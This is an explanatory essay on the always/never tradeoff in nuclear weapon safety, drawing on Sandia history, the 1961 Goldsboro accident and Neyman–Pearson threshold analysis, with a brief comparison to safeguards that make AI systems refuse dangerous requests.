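# The always/never tradeoff in nuclear weapons, safety devices and AI systems

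## What "always" and "never" mean, and where the phrase comes from

The always/never tradeoff is the conflict between requiring a component to act every time it should and requiring it never to act otherwise. The phrase comes from American work on nuclear weapons, where either error could be disastrous. A warhead that fails to detonate after a valid order undermines the threat that deterrence depends on, and one that detonates without a valid order could destroy a city in peacetime. Airbags, fire alarms and reactor shutdown systems must meet the same two requirements at lower stakes, and so must the safeguards that make an AI system refuse dangerous requests.

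Sandia National Laboratories engineers the non-nuclear components of American nuclear weapons. *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018), a set of slides from Sandia's safety assessors, states that the weapons must always work if the president authorises them and must never work if the president does not. The title slide pairs the first requirement with "reliability" and the second with "safety".

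### Two requirements and two errors

Engineers use the word *demand* for a situation in which a component is supposed to act. Under the always requirement, the component must act on every demand, and its reliability measures how well it does so. A failure to act, or miss, is a demand on which the component does not act. Under the never requirement, the component must not act when there is no demand. An unwanted action is an action without a demand, which different trades call a false alarm, a spurious trip or a false activation.

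An airbag can fail in both ways. Its demand is a severe crash. Staying folded while the driver hits the steering wheel is a failure to act, and inflating on a bumpy road is an unwanted action. Brewer uses the airbag as the standard example of an active safety feature, which has to change state before it protects anybody. His example of a passive feature is a physical barrier, which is already in its safe state and needs no trigger. The always/never problem applies only to features that have to act, because a passive one such as a concrete wall can be too weak but cannot go off at the wrong moment.

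The two requirements do not logically contradict each other, since they cover different situations. A component that acted on every demand and on nothing else would satisfy both. In practice, though, a measure that helps meet one can make the other harder to meet. Eric Schlosser, the journalist whose book *Command and Control* (2013) brought the phrase to a wide public, gave a simple example in *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023). If crews store a bomb's nuclear capsule, the core of fissile material, outside the weapon, the bomb cannot produce a nuclear explosion by accident. But the crew also cannot use it until somebody has installed the capsule and closed the weapon up, which takes quite a while.

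Early American bombs worked this way. In March 1958, a B-47 bomber accidentally dropped one without its core over Mars Bluff, South Carolina, according to *Command and Control*, the London Review of Books' review of Schlosser's book. The conventional explosive went off in a family's back yard, dug a 35-foot crater and killed six chickens, but there was no nuclear detonation. Weapon makers first developed designs with the core sealed inside in the mid-1950s. These designs removed the slow assembly step, but also the protection that a separate core had provided at Mars Bluff.

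"Always" means that a weapon must be ready when needed as well as work, so one that works perfectly but an hour too late fails the requirement. "Never" covers both accidents and deliberate misuse, which specialists often treat separately. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Workshop on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety and Security* (2019) uses "safety" for measures against accidental detonation or the scattering of plutonium, and "security" for measures against unauthorised access or use. It calls the two together, including control over use, "surety". Where Sandia's slides put only "safety" beside "never", the word has to include security too, because a stolen weapon that works violates "never if not authorised" as much as a dropped one that explodes.

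Neither word is literal. According to Brewer, "never" means a chance of less than one in a billion of an unintended nuclear detonation over a weapon's lifetime, and less than one in a million in any credible accident. A designer can work towards probabilities this small, but not towards zero.

The two errors also differ in how often they can occur. According to the London Review of Books, the United States has built some 70,000 nuclear weapons since the Second World War, and when the review appeared none had detonated by accident or without authority. No country had detonated one on purpose since 9 August 1945, except in tests. War has therefore tested the always requirement twice, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while the never requirement has applied to every weapon in every hour of its existence. Similarly, an airbag spends years in a car that may crash once. The rate of misses is a share of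 the few occasions when the device is needed, and the rate of unwanted actions is a share of all other occasions, so comparing the two percentages means little.

### Where the phrase comes from

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near-accidents in the American nuclear forces, attributes the phrase to fellow political scientist Peter Feaver, who wrote *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a book on civilian control of the arsenal. Milan reproduces the passage in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Sagan argues that political authorities asked the military commands to do the impossible. They wanted forces able and willing to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day of the year, even after a catastrophic attack on the United States. They also wanted there never to be a serious accident, an accidental detonation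 or an unauthorised use. Sagan thought the commands had done worse than the public knew but better than anyone should have expected, and he did not blame the failures he had found on incompetence.

Feaver himself is more measured. In *Statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee*, Feaver (2017) discussed who may order a nuclear strike and placed the "always/never dilemma" at the heart of nuclear command and control. He said that measures that improve one side *can* compromise the other. He saw no single optimal solution, only a balance that leaders have to keep managing as technology and the state of the world change. Schlosser put it more mildly still, telling Drollette that the design criteria for the two sides "sometimes conflict". Descriptions of the tradeoff therefore range from "impossible" to "sometimes", and quoting the phrase doesn't establish which is closer to the truth.

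Sandia made the phrase the title of a 143-minute documentary, *Always/Never: The Quest for Safety, Control, and Survivability*, which it completed in 2010. Burr (2014), in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, presented the film in full for the first time, after the government had released it under the Freedom of Information Act. Sandia Lab News (2015) announced the laboratory's own release the following June. The laboratory explains the title in a press notice, Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*. After the Second World War, American policymakers chose to rely heavily on nuclear weapons as a deterrent, and they wanted weapons that would always work when called upon and never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malice. In the same notice, a deputy director of the laboratory says the "Always/Never paradigm" still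 pervades Sandia.

It is unclear whether engineers or scholars used the phrase first. Sagan's remark shows that Feaver was using it by 1993 at the latest, but Sagan wrote only that Feaver "has used" it, not that Feaver coined it. Sandia's notice dates the two requirements to the late 1940s, earlier than any dated use of the phrase, but gives no date for the phrase itself. The film is much later than Sagan's book and includes an interview with him, so the laboratory could have taken the phrase from academics. It is just as possible that weapon engineers had been using it among themselves for decades, in offices whose paperwork stayed secret.

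Schlosser's book came out between the film's completion and its release, and according to Burr the two drew on some of the same people, among them Robert Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer who had spent years pressing for safer weapons. Newsday's review, *Eric Schlosser's Command and Control tracks nuclear mishaps*, quotes the book's ideal of a weapon that goes off every time "it was supposed to" and at no other time. Sandia's version is similar, but its slides tie both requirements to the president's authority. Schlosser's "supposed to" doesn't specify who decides, which matters a great deal in one kind of case.

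### The device and the command system

People apply the phrase to both the device and the command system. For the device, the question is whether the warhead will detonate. The command system includes the warning sensors, the president and advisers, the communication links, and the officers and crews who receive the orders, and the question is whether the forces will carry out valid orders and no others. Schlosser's sentence about detonation concerns the device, while Sagan and Feaver were writing about organisations. Bunk's *Almost Everything in “Dr. Strangelove” Was True* (2014), an excerpt from a magazine essay by Schlosser, applies the phrase to command as well, noting that the systems that keep weapons available in wartime may be quite different from those that prevent their unauthorised use in peacetime.

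At the command level, the two requirements are called positive control, the assurance that the forces will carry out an authorised order, and negative control, the assurance that nothing happens without one. Outside analysts use the terms in this sense more consistently than the armed services do.

A weapon can be protected at one level but not the other. The environmental sensing devices that Feaver described to the senators block detonation unless the weapon goes through the exact sequence of physical effects, such as spin and change of altitude, that intended use produces. They prevent detonation if someone drops or bumps a bomb, but they would not help if a crew launched a missile without orders, because the missile's flight would produce the required sequence. The United States fitted some weapons with permissive action links to guard against that danger. These are coded locks that leave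 a weapon inert until someone enters the right code, so they serve negative control even though they are hardware inside the device.

Before those locks existed, negative control could be very weak. Burr retells a story from Sandia's film. In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited an airbase in West Germany where German fighter-bombers stood loaded with American nuclear bombs. He asked the young American sentry what he would do if the German pilots ran out to take off and nobody had told him it was all right. The sentry was not sure. Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs. Making the bombs safe against fire and impact would not have helped here, because the worry was that someone would use a working bomb without authorization.

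The 1980 accident at the centre of Schlosser's book is the reverse case. At Damascus, Arkansas, a maintenance man dropped a wrench socket, which pierced the fuel tank of a Titan II missile. The missile later exploded in its silo and threw its nine-megaton warhead into a ditch hundreds of yards away. The warhead did not detonate. That outcome depended on how the warhead responded to the explosion, not on codes or chains of command, since nobody had given an order.

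The tradeoff takes a different form at each level. For the device, an example is Schlosser's capsule, a physical barrier that adds delay. For the command system, Feaver gives the example of pre-delegation, in which a president authorizes lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. An enemy can then no longer disarm the country by killing its leaders, but more people might use a weapon without authority or in the confusion of battle. The Bunk excerpt lists the questions that led President Eisenhower towards such arrangements: what if Soviet bombers were on their way and nobody could reach the president, or a surprise attack had killed him? People have disagreed ever since about how far to go in guarding against these possibilities.

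People in the command system also differ from circuits in having a will. Sagan's list includes the word "willing", and Feaver asked whether the operators at the bottom of the chain would carry out their assignment. He therefore ranked rules, such as who holds the codes, above technology in importance, and the people who keep or bend the rules above both.

Each level also takes its definition of a demand from the one above. For the warhead, a demand is the correct sequence of signals and physical effects. For the launch crew, it is an authenticated order. For a president who intends only to retaliate, it is a real attack. An error at the top therefore reaches everyone below as a genuine demand, and no lock, code or sensor in a warhead can correct it. On 25 January 1995, according to the London Review of Books, a Norwegian research rocket set off alarms in the Kremlin, although Russia had received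 notice of the launch. Boris Yeltsin retrieved his launch codes and prepared to retaliate. Some minutes passed before the Russians declared a false alarm. If he had ordered a launch, the order would have been valid, so every crew that obeyed and every warhead that exploded would have met a requirement worded like Sandia's. By Schlosser's wording, the warheads would all have detonated when they were not supposed to.

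### Fail-safe and fail-deadly

The terms *fail-safe* and *fail-deadly* often appear alongside always and never, and people sometimes treat them as synonyms. A fail-safe component goes into a harmless state when it breaks or loses power, while a fail-deadly one is designed so that a breakdown leads towards the dangerous action. A bomb whose firing circuit goes dead in a fire is fail-safe. A nuclear force whose commanders may launch once they have lost contact with the president is closer to fail-deadly, but not fully so, because somebody still has to choose to launch. Eisenhower accepted an arrangement like this despite his fear, quoted in the London Review of Books, that an officer might do "something foolish down the chain of command".

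Both terms describe only what happens after something has broken, whereas "always" and "never" also apply to working equipment, which makes plenty of errors. In October 1960 the American early warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a massive missile attack from Siberia with an estimated certainty of 99.9 per cent. The radar had picked up the moon rising over Norway. Officers at the air defence command hesitated partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. A rule about how the radar should behave when it fails would not have prevented the false alarm, because the radar was working.

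Making a component fail-safe can also make a weapon less likely to work when it is needed, which is the "always" side of the tradeoff. Feaver distinguishes a system that fails safe from one that would "fail impotent", his term for a failure that leaves the country without a usable force when it needs one. For a given bomb, the effect of a fault depends on when it occurs. Nobody needs the bomb to work in a burning aircraft on a runway, so a circuit failure there does no harm, which is why weapon designers came to rely on vital parts that fail early. If the same circuit fails on the way to a target, the bomb won't work when it is needed.

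The safe state also depends on the component. A bomb is safe when it does nothing, so a fail-safe bomb gives up some of "always" to protect "never". A train's air brakes are safe when they engage. If a hose separates and the pressure drops, the brakes stop the train even if no one wanted it to stop. This design gives up some of "never", by allowing unwanted stops, to protect "always".

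## The argument that anything able to act can act when it should not

A bomb can explode by accident because engineers built it to explode on purpose. The explosive, the fissile core and the firing circuit make it useful in a war, and they also make it dangerous in a plane crash. The same reasoning applies to any component that has to act:

1. To act on demand, a component must already hold everything the action needs except a trigger.
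2. The trigger must be a state of the world that the component can register, such as a voltage, a sharp deceleration or a coded message.
3. Something other than a real demand can produce that state, or can set off the action without it.
4. A working component therefore has some chance of unwanted action.

Premise 1 depends on how much time a demand allows. A crew with an hour to respond can keep half of the bomb in another building, but a crew with only a few seconds needs the whole bomb already assembled. Premise 2 holds because no component can detect the demand itself. An airbag's sensor measures deceleration, not whether a crash will injure the driver, and a bomb detects current on a wire, not a president's decision.

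That gap makes premise 3 plausible, and it can lead to a wrong action in two ways. One is imitation, where something other than the intended cause produces the right trigger. Schlosser told Drollette that Harold Agnew, on a visit to a NATO base in 1960, watched handlers pull the arming wires out of a Mark 7 bomb as they unloaded it from a plane. Pulling the wires started the arming sequence, whatever the reason for pulling them.

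The other is bypass, where energy reaches the working parts by a route the designer did not intend. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, describes a case from his army service in 1952–53. Instructors liked to wire faults into a training warhead for technicians to find. Its detonators and explosive were inert. One technician noticed that battery power had come on too early and pulled out the arming plug to make the warhead safe, but this fired the detonator wires. In a real warhead, hundreds of pounds of high explosive would have gone off and killed the crew.

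The argument also applies to actions smaller than an explosion. In December 1964, someone checking the electronics of a Minuteman missile in South Dakota repeatedly took out a fuse and put it back. According to the National Security Archive (2022), which publishes declassified documents, this fired one of the small rockets that push the warhead section away from the missile in flight. The rocket was in working order but fired at the wrong time, and the warhead section fell 75 feet to the silo floor.

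### A component that never acts

A concrete block shaped like a bomb satisfies the never requirement perfectly but is useless. Computer scientists describe this precisely with a distinction Leslie Lamport drew in 1977 in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. A safety property is a claim that nothing bad ever happens in a program, and a liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens. If two programs share a printer, "they never print at the same time" is a safety property, and "each program that asks to print eventually does" is a liveness property. A printer that refuses every request satisfies the first but violates the second.

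Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave the general definitions in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treated a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at a definite point, after which no continuation can repair the violation. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be continued in a way that satisfies the property. They proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property.

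The never requirement is a safety property in this sense, because nothing that happens after an unauthorised detonation can undo it. The always requirement has a deadline, since a warhead that detonates "eventually" is useless, and missing that deadline is also a definite and irreparable violation. Strictly speaking, "act within ten seconds of a valid order" is therefore a safety property too. The comparison still holds on its main point, that doing nothing satisfies the never requirement and fails the always requirement.

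Programmers routinely write software that satisfies both kinds of property. In 1974 Lamport published a method for sharing a resource so that no two users ever hold it at once and everyone who asks gets a turn. The always/never conflict does not arise there because his proof defines a request as a certain value in memory, so every request is genuine and nothing else can imitate one. The proof therefore assumes that premise 3 is false, and nobody can assume that about a bomb falling out of an aircraft.

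### Bombs in two pieces

Until the mid-1950s, American nuclear bombs were usually almost as inert as the concrete block. Stevens, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia for most of his career, explains that a custodian from a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, held their nuclear capsules separately. He calls this control "absolute, not probabilistic" against everything except deliberate human action. A fire or a fall could still set off the high explosive, as at Mars Bluff, but no accident could supply the missing capsule. Premise 1 was therefore false of a bomb in storage, and the conclusion did not follow.

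This protection made the weapons slower to prepare. In one early design, the crew put the core in by hand after take-off. The batteries were an even bigger obstacle, because crews had to charge them first and they then lasted less than a month inside the weapon. According to Stevens, the armed services didn't mind, because they expected long warning of any attack.

Separation also shifted some of the danger to assembly. The essay *nuclear safety* (2023), published on the personal technology blog *computers are bad*, points out that crews had to assemble these weapons in a hurry, handling high explosive and radioactive metal. A mistake could ruin the weapon, contaminate the site or kill the crew. A weapon that could be assembled in the field was also hard to protect against tampering.

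Designers then gradually gave up the separation. Some later bombs carried the capsule inside the case, and motorised screws drove it into place in flight. Stevens rates this design as highly safe, but no longer absolutely safe. The safety margin shrank as designers put more fissile material into the pit, the hollow centre of the explosive, to get bigger yields. The navy kept a version of the old principle for much longer. It wanted each weapon to have a removable part that the local commander could keep until the weapon was needed. The delay in inserting this part became intolerable on submarine-launched missiles.

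### Sealed weapons

A sealed-pit weapon has its core permanently inside a shell of high explosive. The first, the W25, was a small warhead for an air-to-air missile and entered service in 1957. Sealed-pit designs used scarce fissile material more efficiently. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, adds that they needed much less maintenance and could meet the armed services' demands for alert forces.

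In the same years Sandia replaced the old batteries with thermal ones, which keep indefinitely and are inert until an electrical pulse heats them, when they deliver power at once. Engineers called the result a "wooden bomb" because in principle a crew could store it with as little care as a piece of wood. The wooden bomb is an example of premise 1. Stevens observes that it contained everything needed for a detonation for as long as it was in service, so nobody could clearly tell a peacetime configuration from a wartime one.

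Safety now depended on accidental detonation being improbable, rather than on a part being missing from the weapon. In March 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, judged that safety controls, including the "four separate control mechanisms" needed to detonate a weapon, reduced the risk to a "negligible factor". Their papers appear in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). One of the papers also required part of the Strategic Air Command, the bomber force, to be on continual alert and fully armed. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, worried separately that a crash could scatter plutonium over the surrounding country even without a nuclear explosion. Crashes did so in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968.

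### Goldsboro, January 1961

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, which the crew had not armed, fell from the aircraft between 10,000 and 2,000 feet. Each had a yield of about four megatons, which the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) puts at 260 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

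*Accident Report of B52G Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base North Carolina* (1961) records that Sandia investigators spent a week collecting information at the site. Sandia's reports, which the government released in stages over the following decades, contain enough detail to reconstruct each bomb's fall.

When a crew drops a Mark 39 on purpose, the bomb's departure from the aircraft pulls out the safing pins that keep its electrical generator from working. When the aircraft broke up, lanyards running to the first bomb pulled out its pins too. The parachute opened and the thermal battery came on. In the words of a Sandia film that the historian Alex Wellerstein quotes in *final switch goldsboro 1961* (2013), "As the weapon dropped, power was now coming on". H. D. Bickelman, who investigated for Sandia, concluded that once the pins were out the bomb "went through a normal sequence of events".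 The only exception was its arm/safe switch, which was still at "safe". The bomb landed almost undamaged.

The second bomb's parachute did not open. Without it, the timer never started the high-voltage battery, and the bomb hit the ground in free fall and broke apart. The impact turned the indicator drum of its arm/safe switch to "armed", but also wrecked the contacts needed to carry the current.

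| | First bomb | Second bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzing sequence | Began in the break-up | Began in the break-up |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Battery power for firing | Came on | Never came on |
| Arm/safe switch during the fall | Safe | Safe |
| Arm/safe switch after impact | Safe | Drum at "armed", contacts broken |
| Condition on the ground | Almost intact | In pieces |

Part of one bomb, containing uranium, is still there. Searchers dug 50 feet into waterlogged farmland without reaching it, and the air force bought the right to stop anyone else from digging.

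Accounts differ on which switch kept the first bomb from detonating. The National Security Archive and a photo caption in Schlosser's interview identify it as the T-249. But Stevens describes the T-249 as a control box in the aircraft that sent power to a separate arm/safe switch inside each bomb. A drum that turned when the second bomb hit a field must have been in the bomb. The accounts probably describe two ends of the same circuit. Nobody in the aircraft had set the control to "arm", so the switch in the bomb stayed open.

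It was also the only switch of its kind in the bomb. In 1955 two Sandia engineers had disagreed about how many a sealed weapon needed. Don Cotter wanted one in the low-voltage circuit and another in the high-voltage circuit, while Lee Hollingsworth thought the low-voltage switch was enough. Neither changed his mind, so Sandia built some weapons with one switch and some with two. The Mark 39 had one because Hollingsworth was responsible for it.

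Goldsboro supports premise 3 for some steps of the sequence and not for others. The pins, the parachute and the battery all responded to the physical effects of leaving an aircraft, which are much the same whether a crew drops the bomb or the aircraft disintegrates around it. Donnell gives this similarity as the main lesson that Sandia drew. The arm/safe switch held because it required a signal from a person, which a fall does not produce.

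### How close it came

In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapon safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident in a memo headed "How I learned to mistrust the H-Bomb". He found that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed to stop the sequence. He wrote that the fourth, a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch", stood between the country and a catastrophe (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). Jones also thought it credible that a short circuit during the break-up could have put current on the arming line, bypassing the crew's control. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had earlier said that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted an explosion.

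The same facts can also be read as less alarming, because the switch was there to prevent a detonation that nobody had ordered, and it did. But Schlosser told Drollette that other identical switches later turned out to be defective, and the National Security Archive adds that the same type of switch had failed in other incidents.

There has been less agreement about the second bomb. The Archive published Sandia's report on 9 June 2014 with a summary saying that the bomb could have detonated if the impact had not damaged the switch contacts. Boing Boing's *new truths revealed about 1961* (2014) reposted that wording the next day. On 11 June, the Archive updated its account to say that the second bomb was not close to detonation. The correction makes sense because the high-voltage battery had never started, so even intact contacts would have had no firing power to pass on.

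*Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen* includes an older account that describes both bombs as unarmed and without nuclear capsules. Without capsules, a nuclear explosion would have been impossible. According to a correction on the same page, however, the bombs were most likely sealed-pit weapons, which had no removable capsules. The Archive also treats them as sealed.

So the first bomb was one step from detonation and the second was further away. "One step" counts the remaining barriers and doesn't give the probability that the last one would fail. North Carolina was in serious danger that night if the last switch would have failed in one such fall out of a hundred, but the bomb was fairly safe, even with everything else gone, if the switch would have failed in only one out of a million. The later defects make one in a million hard to believe, but they don't establish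 that the chance was one in a hundred.

### Could a trigger be impossible to imitate?

Premise 3 is an empirical claim that could be false, since engineers may be able to find a trigger that no accident will ever produce. The Goldsboro accident gives this objection some support, because the only barrier that held was the one that required a human decision. That barrier was a switch, and its weakness was that it responded to ordinary 28-volt current, which is common in aircraft wiring. Sandia's engineers later replaced this kind of signal with the unique signal, a pattern designed to be very unlikely to occur by accident.

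Bypass is harder to rule out, because it depends on routes the designer has not thought of. Early weapon designers assumed that soldered joints would come apart in an accident and that a short circuit to ground would leave the bomb a dud. According to Donnell, they had no technical basis for this, and some short circuits could cause further faults and make the bomb more dangerous. In Sandia's tests under accident conditions, cables, circuit boards and arming switches behaved unpredictably and let electricity through towards the charging circuits.

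People can also deliberately bypass a trigger. In January 1958 an air force safety group reviewed a warhead for the first long-range missiles. The design team considered the warhead inert until it received two separate signals, which would come only in flight. The group still concluded, as it had for every other warhead it had examined, that anyone who knew the circuits and had a little equipment and time could detonate it.

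None of this shows that premise 3 must hold for every possible design. Engineers can find the routes and close them one at a time, and the argument sets no limit on how many they can close. The argument does show that a designer who claims to have closed them all needs evidence, because the system still has the capability that the barriers are meant to block.

### Is the remaining chance too small to matter?

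A person can accept the argument and still not worry about it, because almost everything has some chance of happening and engineers ignore most of these possibilities. For instance, weapon designers assume that an accident will set off the high explosive at a single point. Stevens notes that the chance of it starting at two points is not zero, but that specialists agreed to disregard it.

Schlosser does not accept this. He told Drollette that if the odds of an accidental detonation are greater than zero, one will happen, perhaps tomorrow or perhaps in a million years. This is mathematically correct if time is unlimited and the yearly chance does not fall towards zero. If the chance is *p* each year, the chance of at least one detonation in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as *n* grows. In the late 1960s a review set a limit of one in a million per year for the whole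 arsenal. If weapons really met that limit, the chance over a century would be about one in ten thousand, and most people would worry more about other risks.

The objection therefore succeeds if the number is right, but history gives good reason to doubt such numbers. A few months after the Joint Chiefs called the risk negligible, an officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". Less than three years later, a single crash defeated three of a bomb's four safety devices. Carl Carlson, a young physicist at Sandia, was more careful in a 1959 study. He estimated the chance of a spontaneous detonation at one in a hundred million, but left human error out of that figure and wrote that military readiness made safety a matter of "playing percentages".

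By the mid-1970s, Sandia's specialists were even less sure. When they reviewed the stockpile, they found that for some accident conditions they could not predict when a weapon would detonate or show analytically how unsafe it was. Senior officials pointed out that no weapon had ever detonated by accident and settled for further studies and gradual replacement.

That record is weaker evidence than it sounds. The Pentagon's official list has 32 accidents, none of which led to a nuclear detonation. If the accidents were independent and each had a 9 per cent chance of causing a detonation, a run of 32 without one would still occur about one time in twenty. By Schlosser's count, half of the accidents on the list could not have produced a nuclear detonation. With only 16 real trials, a clean run would be equally likely even if the chance per accident were 17 per cent. The record is compatible with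 a risk of one in a million per accident, and also with a risk many thousands of times larger. Confidence in the smaller figure has to come from knowing how the weapon works. Stevens doubted that anyone could know enough, and the National Security Archive quotes his view that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

The two objections reduce the argument to a claim about degree. A component that has to act quickly has some chance of acting when it should not, and that chance depends on how easily something else can produce the trigger or bypass it. Designers can make the chance very small, but to be sure it is zero they have to remove something the action needs, as they did with the capsule, and the component is then slower to act. Some components, possibly including language models, may have no such part to remove.

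The argument allows for changes that improve both safety and readiness, such as removing the lanyards that pulled the pins at Goldsboro. General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, had asked for their removal in February 1959 because he thought other arrangements would work better in operation. After the crash, Sandia's analysts wanted them removed because the lanyards had helped to start the arming sequence, and a programme to remove them was already under way. A stricter trigger, however, can reduce readiness, because a real demand may also fail to meet it, and the component then does not act when it should.

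## Why one threshold trades one error for the other

A component receives evidence, such as a deceleration, a voltage or a heart rate, and must classify the situation as "demand" or "no demand" from that alone. Statisticians treat this as a testing problem. The threshold is the strength of evidence at which the component acts. Raising it can make the component miss more real demands, and how many more depends on how often real demands and other situations produce the same evidence.

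### The best use of the evidence

Suppose an airbag's sensor can give only three readings, with these invented probabilities:

| Reading | Probability in a severe crash | Probability in any other jolt | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1% | 95% | 0.01 |
| Sharp | 9% | 4% | 2.25 |
| Violent | 90% | 1% | 90 |

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a reading when there is a demand, divided by its probability when there is none. A violent reading is 90 times as likely in a severe crash as in another jolt, so it is strong evidence of a crash, while a sharp reading is only weak evidence.

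The designer has to choose which readings will inflate the airbag. If only a violent reading inflates it, the airbag misses 10 per cent of severe crashes and inflates in 1 per cent of other jolts. If a sharp reading also inflates it, the airbag misses only 1 per cent of severe crashes but inflates in 5 per cent of other jolts. Inflating on a sharp reading but not on a violent one would be absurd, because the airbag would miss 91 per cent of severe crashes and still inflate in 4 per cent of other jolts.

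Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best rules all make a component act when the likelihood ratio exceeds a fixed threshold. Under this result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule with the same or a lower rate of unwanted action has fewer misses.

The reason is much like getting the most out of a budget. Suppose the designer will tolerate a certain rate of unwanted action. Each reading added to the trigger uses up some of that allowance, namely its probability when there is no demand. In return the component catches more demands, by the reading's probability when there is one. The likelihood ratio is the return per unit spent, so the designer should start with the highest ratios and stop when the allowance runs out. (If the next reading would overshoot the allowance, the component can act on it at random, some of the time.)

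The lemma also explains why a single threshold is enough. Evidence can be as complicated as a radar image, but only its likelihood ratio matters for this decision. A more elaborate rule that uses the same evidence can do no better than the threshold rule. In practice, designers know the two sets of probabilities only roughly, so a real component usually does worse than the limit set by the lemma. Better engineering can then reduce both errors until the component reaches that limit.

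### The exact sense of "cannot"

There is also a limit on the two errors together. Let *A* be the set of readings on which the component acts, P₁(*A*) the probability of getting one of them when there is a demand, and P₀(*A*) the probability when there is none. The rate of unwanted action is α = P₀(*A*), and the miss rate is β = 1 − P₁(*A*). Adding them gives

α + β = 1 − [P₁(*A*) − P₀(*A*)].

The bracket measures how much more often a demand sets off the component than anything else does. Its largest possible value, over every set of readings the designer could choose, is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, or TV. It is 0 when both situations produce the same evidence equally often and 1 when they never produce the same evidence. Therefore, for every rule,

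α + β ≥ 1 − TV.

For the airbag, the best choice is to act on sharp and violent readings, which gives 99% − 5% = 94%. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 6 per cent, however the designer processes these three readings.

Both errors can be zero only if TV is 1, which means that demands and other situations never produce the same evidence, except possibly evidence that has zero probability. This is the exact sense in which a component "cannot" satisfy both requirements. If TV is below 1, the component can eliminate either error, by always acting or by never acting, but not both.

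The limit depends on the evidence, not on the situations themselves. A crew arming a bomb is very different from an aircraft breaking up in the air, but if both put 28 volts on the same wire, a switch that responds only to voltage can't distinguish them, though a different sensor might. In Lamport's programs, nothing can imitate a request, so TV is 1. Premise 3 of the earlier argument, that something other than a demand can produce the trigger, amounts to saying that TV is below 1.

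### A worked example

In a simple case, the evidence is a single number that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 0 when there is no demand and 3 when there is one. A higher number always means a higher likelihood ratio, so the best rule is to act when the number exceeds a fixed threshold.

With the threshold at the midpoint, 1.5, the component makes each error 6.7 per cent of the time. The two error rates sum to 13.4 per cent, the minimum the bound allows. Raising the threshold reduces unwanted action but increases misses, as the third column below shows. The last column gives the misses for a component with better evidence, where the two means are 6 apart.

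| Rate of unwanted action | Threshold | Misses, means 3 apart | Misses, means 6 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 1.50 | 6.7% | 0.0003% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 25% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 54% | 0.2% |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 96% | 10.6% |
| One in a billion | 6.00 | 99.9% | 50% |

With means 3 apart, a threshold that cuts unwanted action to one in a million leaves a component that fails to act about 96 per cent of the time when it should. The bound doesn't show this because it gives only the lowest possible sum of the two error rates, which is 13.4 per cent. A designer who insists on a tiny rate for one error ends up with a sum far above that.

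Each column shows the trade between the two errors, and each row shows the effect of better evidence. With means 6 apart, the designer can also reduce both errors at once. A midpoint threshold of 3 gives a rate of about 0.13 per cent for each, one-fiftieth of the earlier rate.

Taking more readings can provide better evidence. Averaging four independent readings halves the random variation, which has the same effect as moving the means from 3 apart to 6. About ten readings would bring both errors down to roughly one in a million. But collecting them takes time, which an airbag may not have. The readings also have to be independent, and ten readings from a sensor with a loose wire may all be wrong. Several different components can sometimes do better than one because they are less likely to share a fault.

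The smallest rates in the table are accurate only if the bell curve still holds far from the mean, which is hard to check. Suppose one idle situation in 10,000 is an imitation, which produces the same readings as a real demand. With means 6 apart and the threshold at 4.75, the rate of unwanted action is then about 90 in a million instead of one. Raising the threshold would block imitations and real demands in equal proportion. The radar at Thule had this kind of problem in 1960, because the rising moon produced a strong signal, not a borderline one.

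### Rare demands and unequal costs

The lemma gives the best rule for any chosen rate of unwanted action but doesn't say which rate to choose. That depends on how often demands occur and how much each error costs. Let π be the share of decisions that are demands, *C*ₘ the cost of a miss and *C*ᵤ the cost of an unwanted action, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Given a reading *x*, staying idle has an expected cost proportional to π × p₁(*x*) × *C*ₘ, where p₁ is the distribution of readings under a demand. Acting has an expected cost proportional to (1 − π) × p₀(*x*) × *C*ᵤ, where p₀ is the distribution without one. The component should act when staying idle would cost more, which is when

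p₁(*x*) / p₀(*x*) > [(1 − π) / π] × [*C*ᵤ / *C*ₘ].

The left side is the likelihood ratio and the right side is the threshold. If demands and idle situations are equally common and both errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 1, which corresponds to the midpoint in the worked example. The threshold rises as demands become rarer and falls as misses become more harmful.

Suppose that one decision in a million is a demand and that a miss costs 1,000 times as much as an unwanted action. The likelihood ratio then has to exceed about 1,000. The results below count the cost of an unwanted action as one unit:

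| Component | Misses | Unwanted actions per million decisions | Total cost per million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
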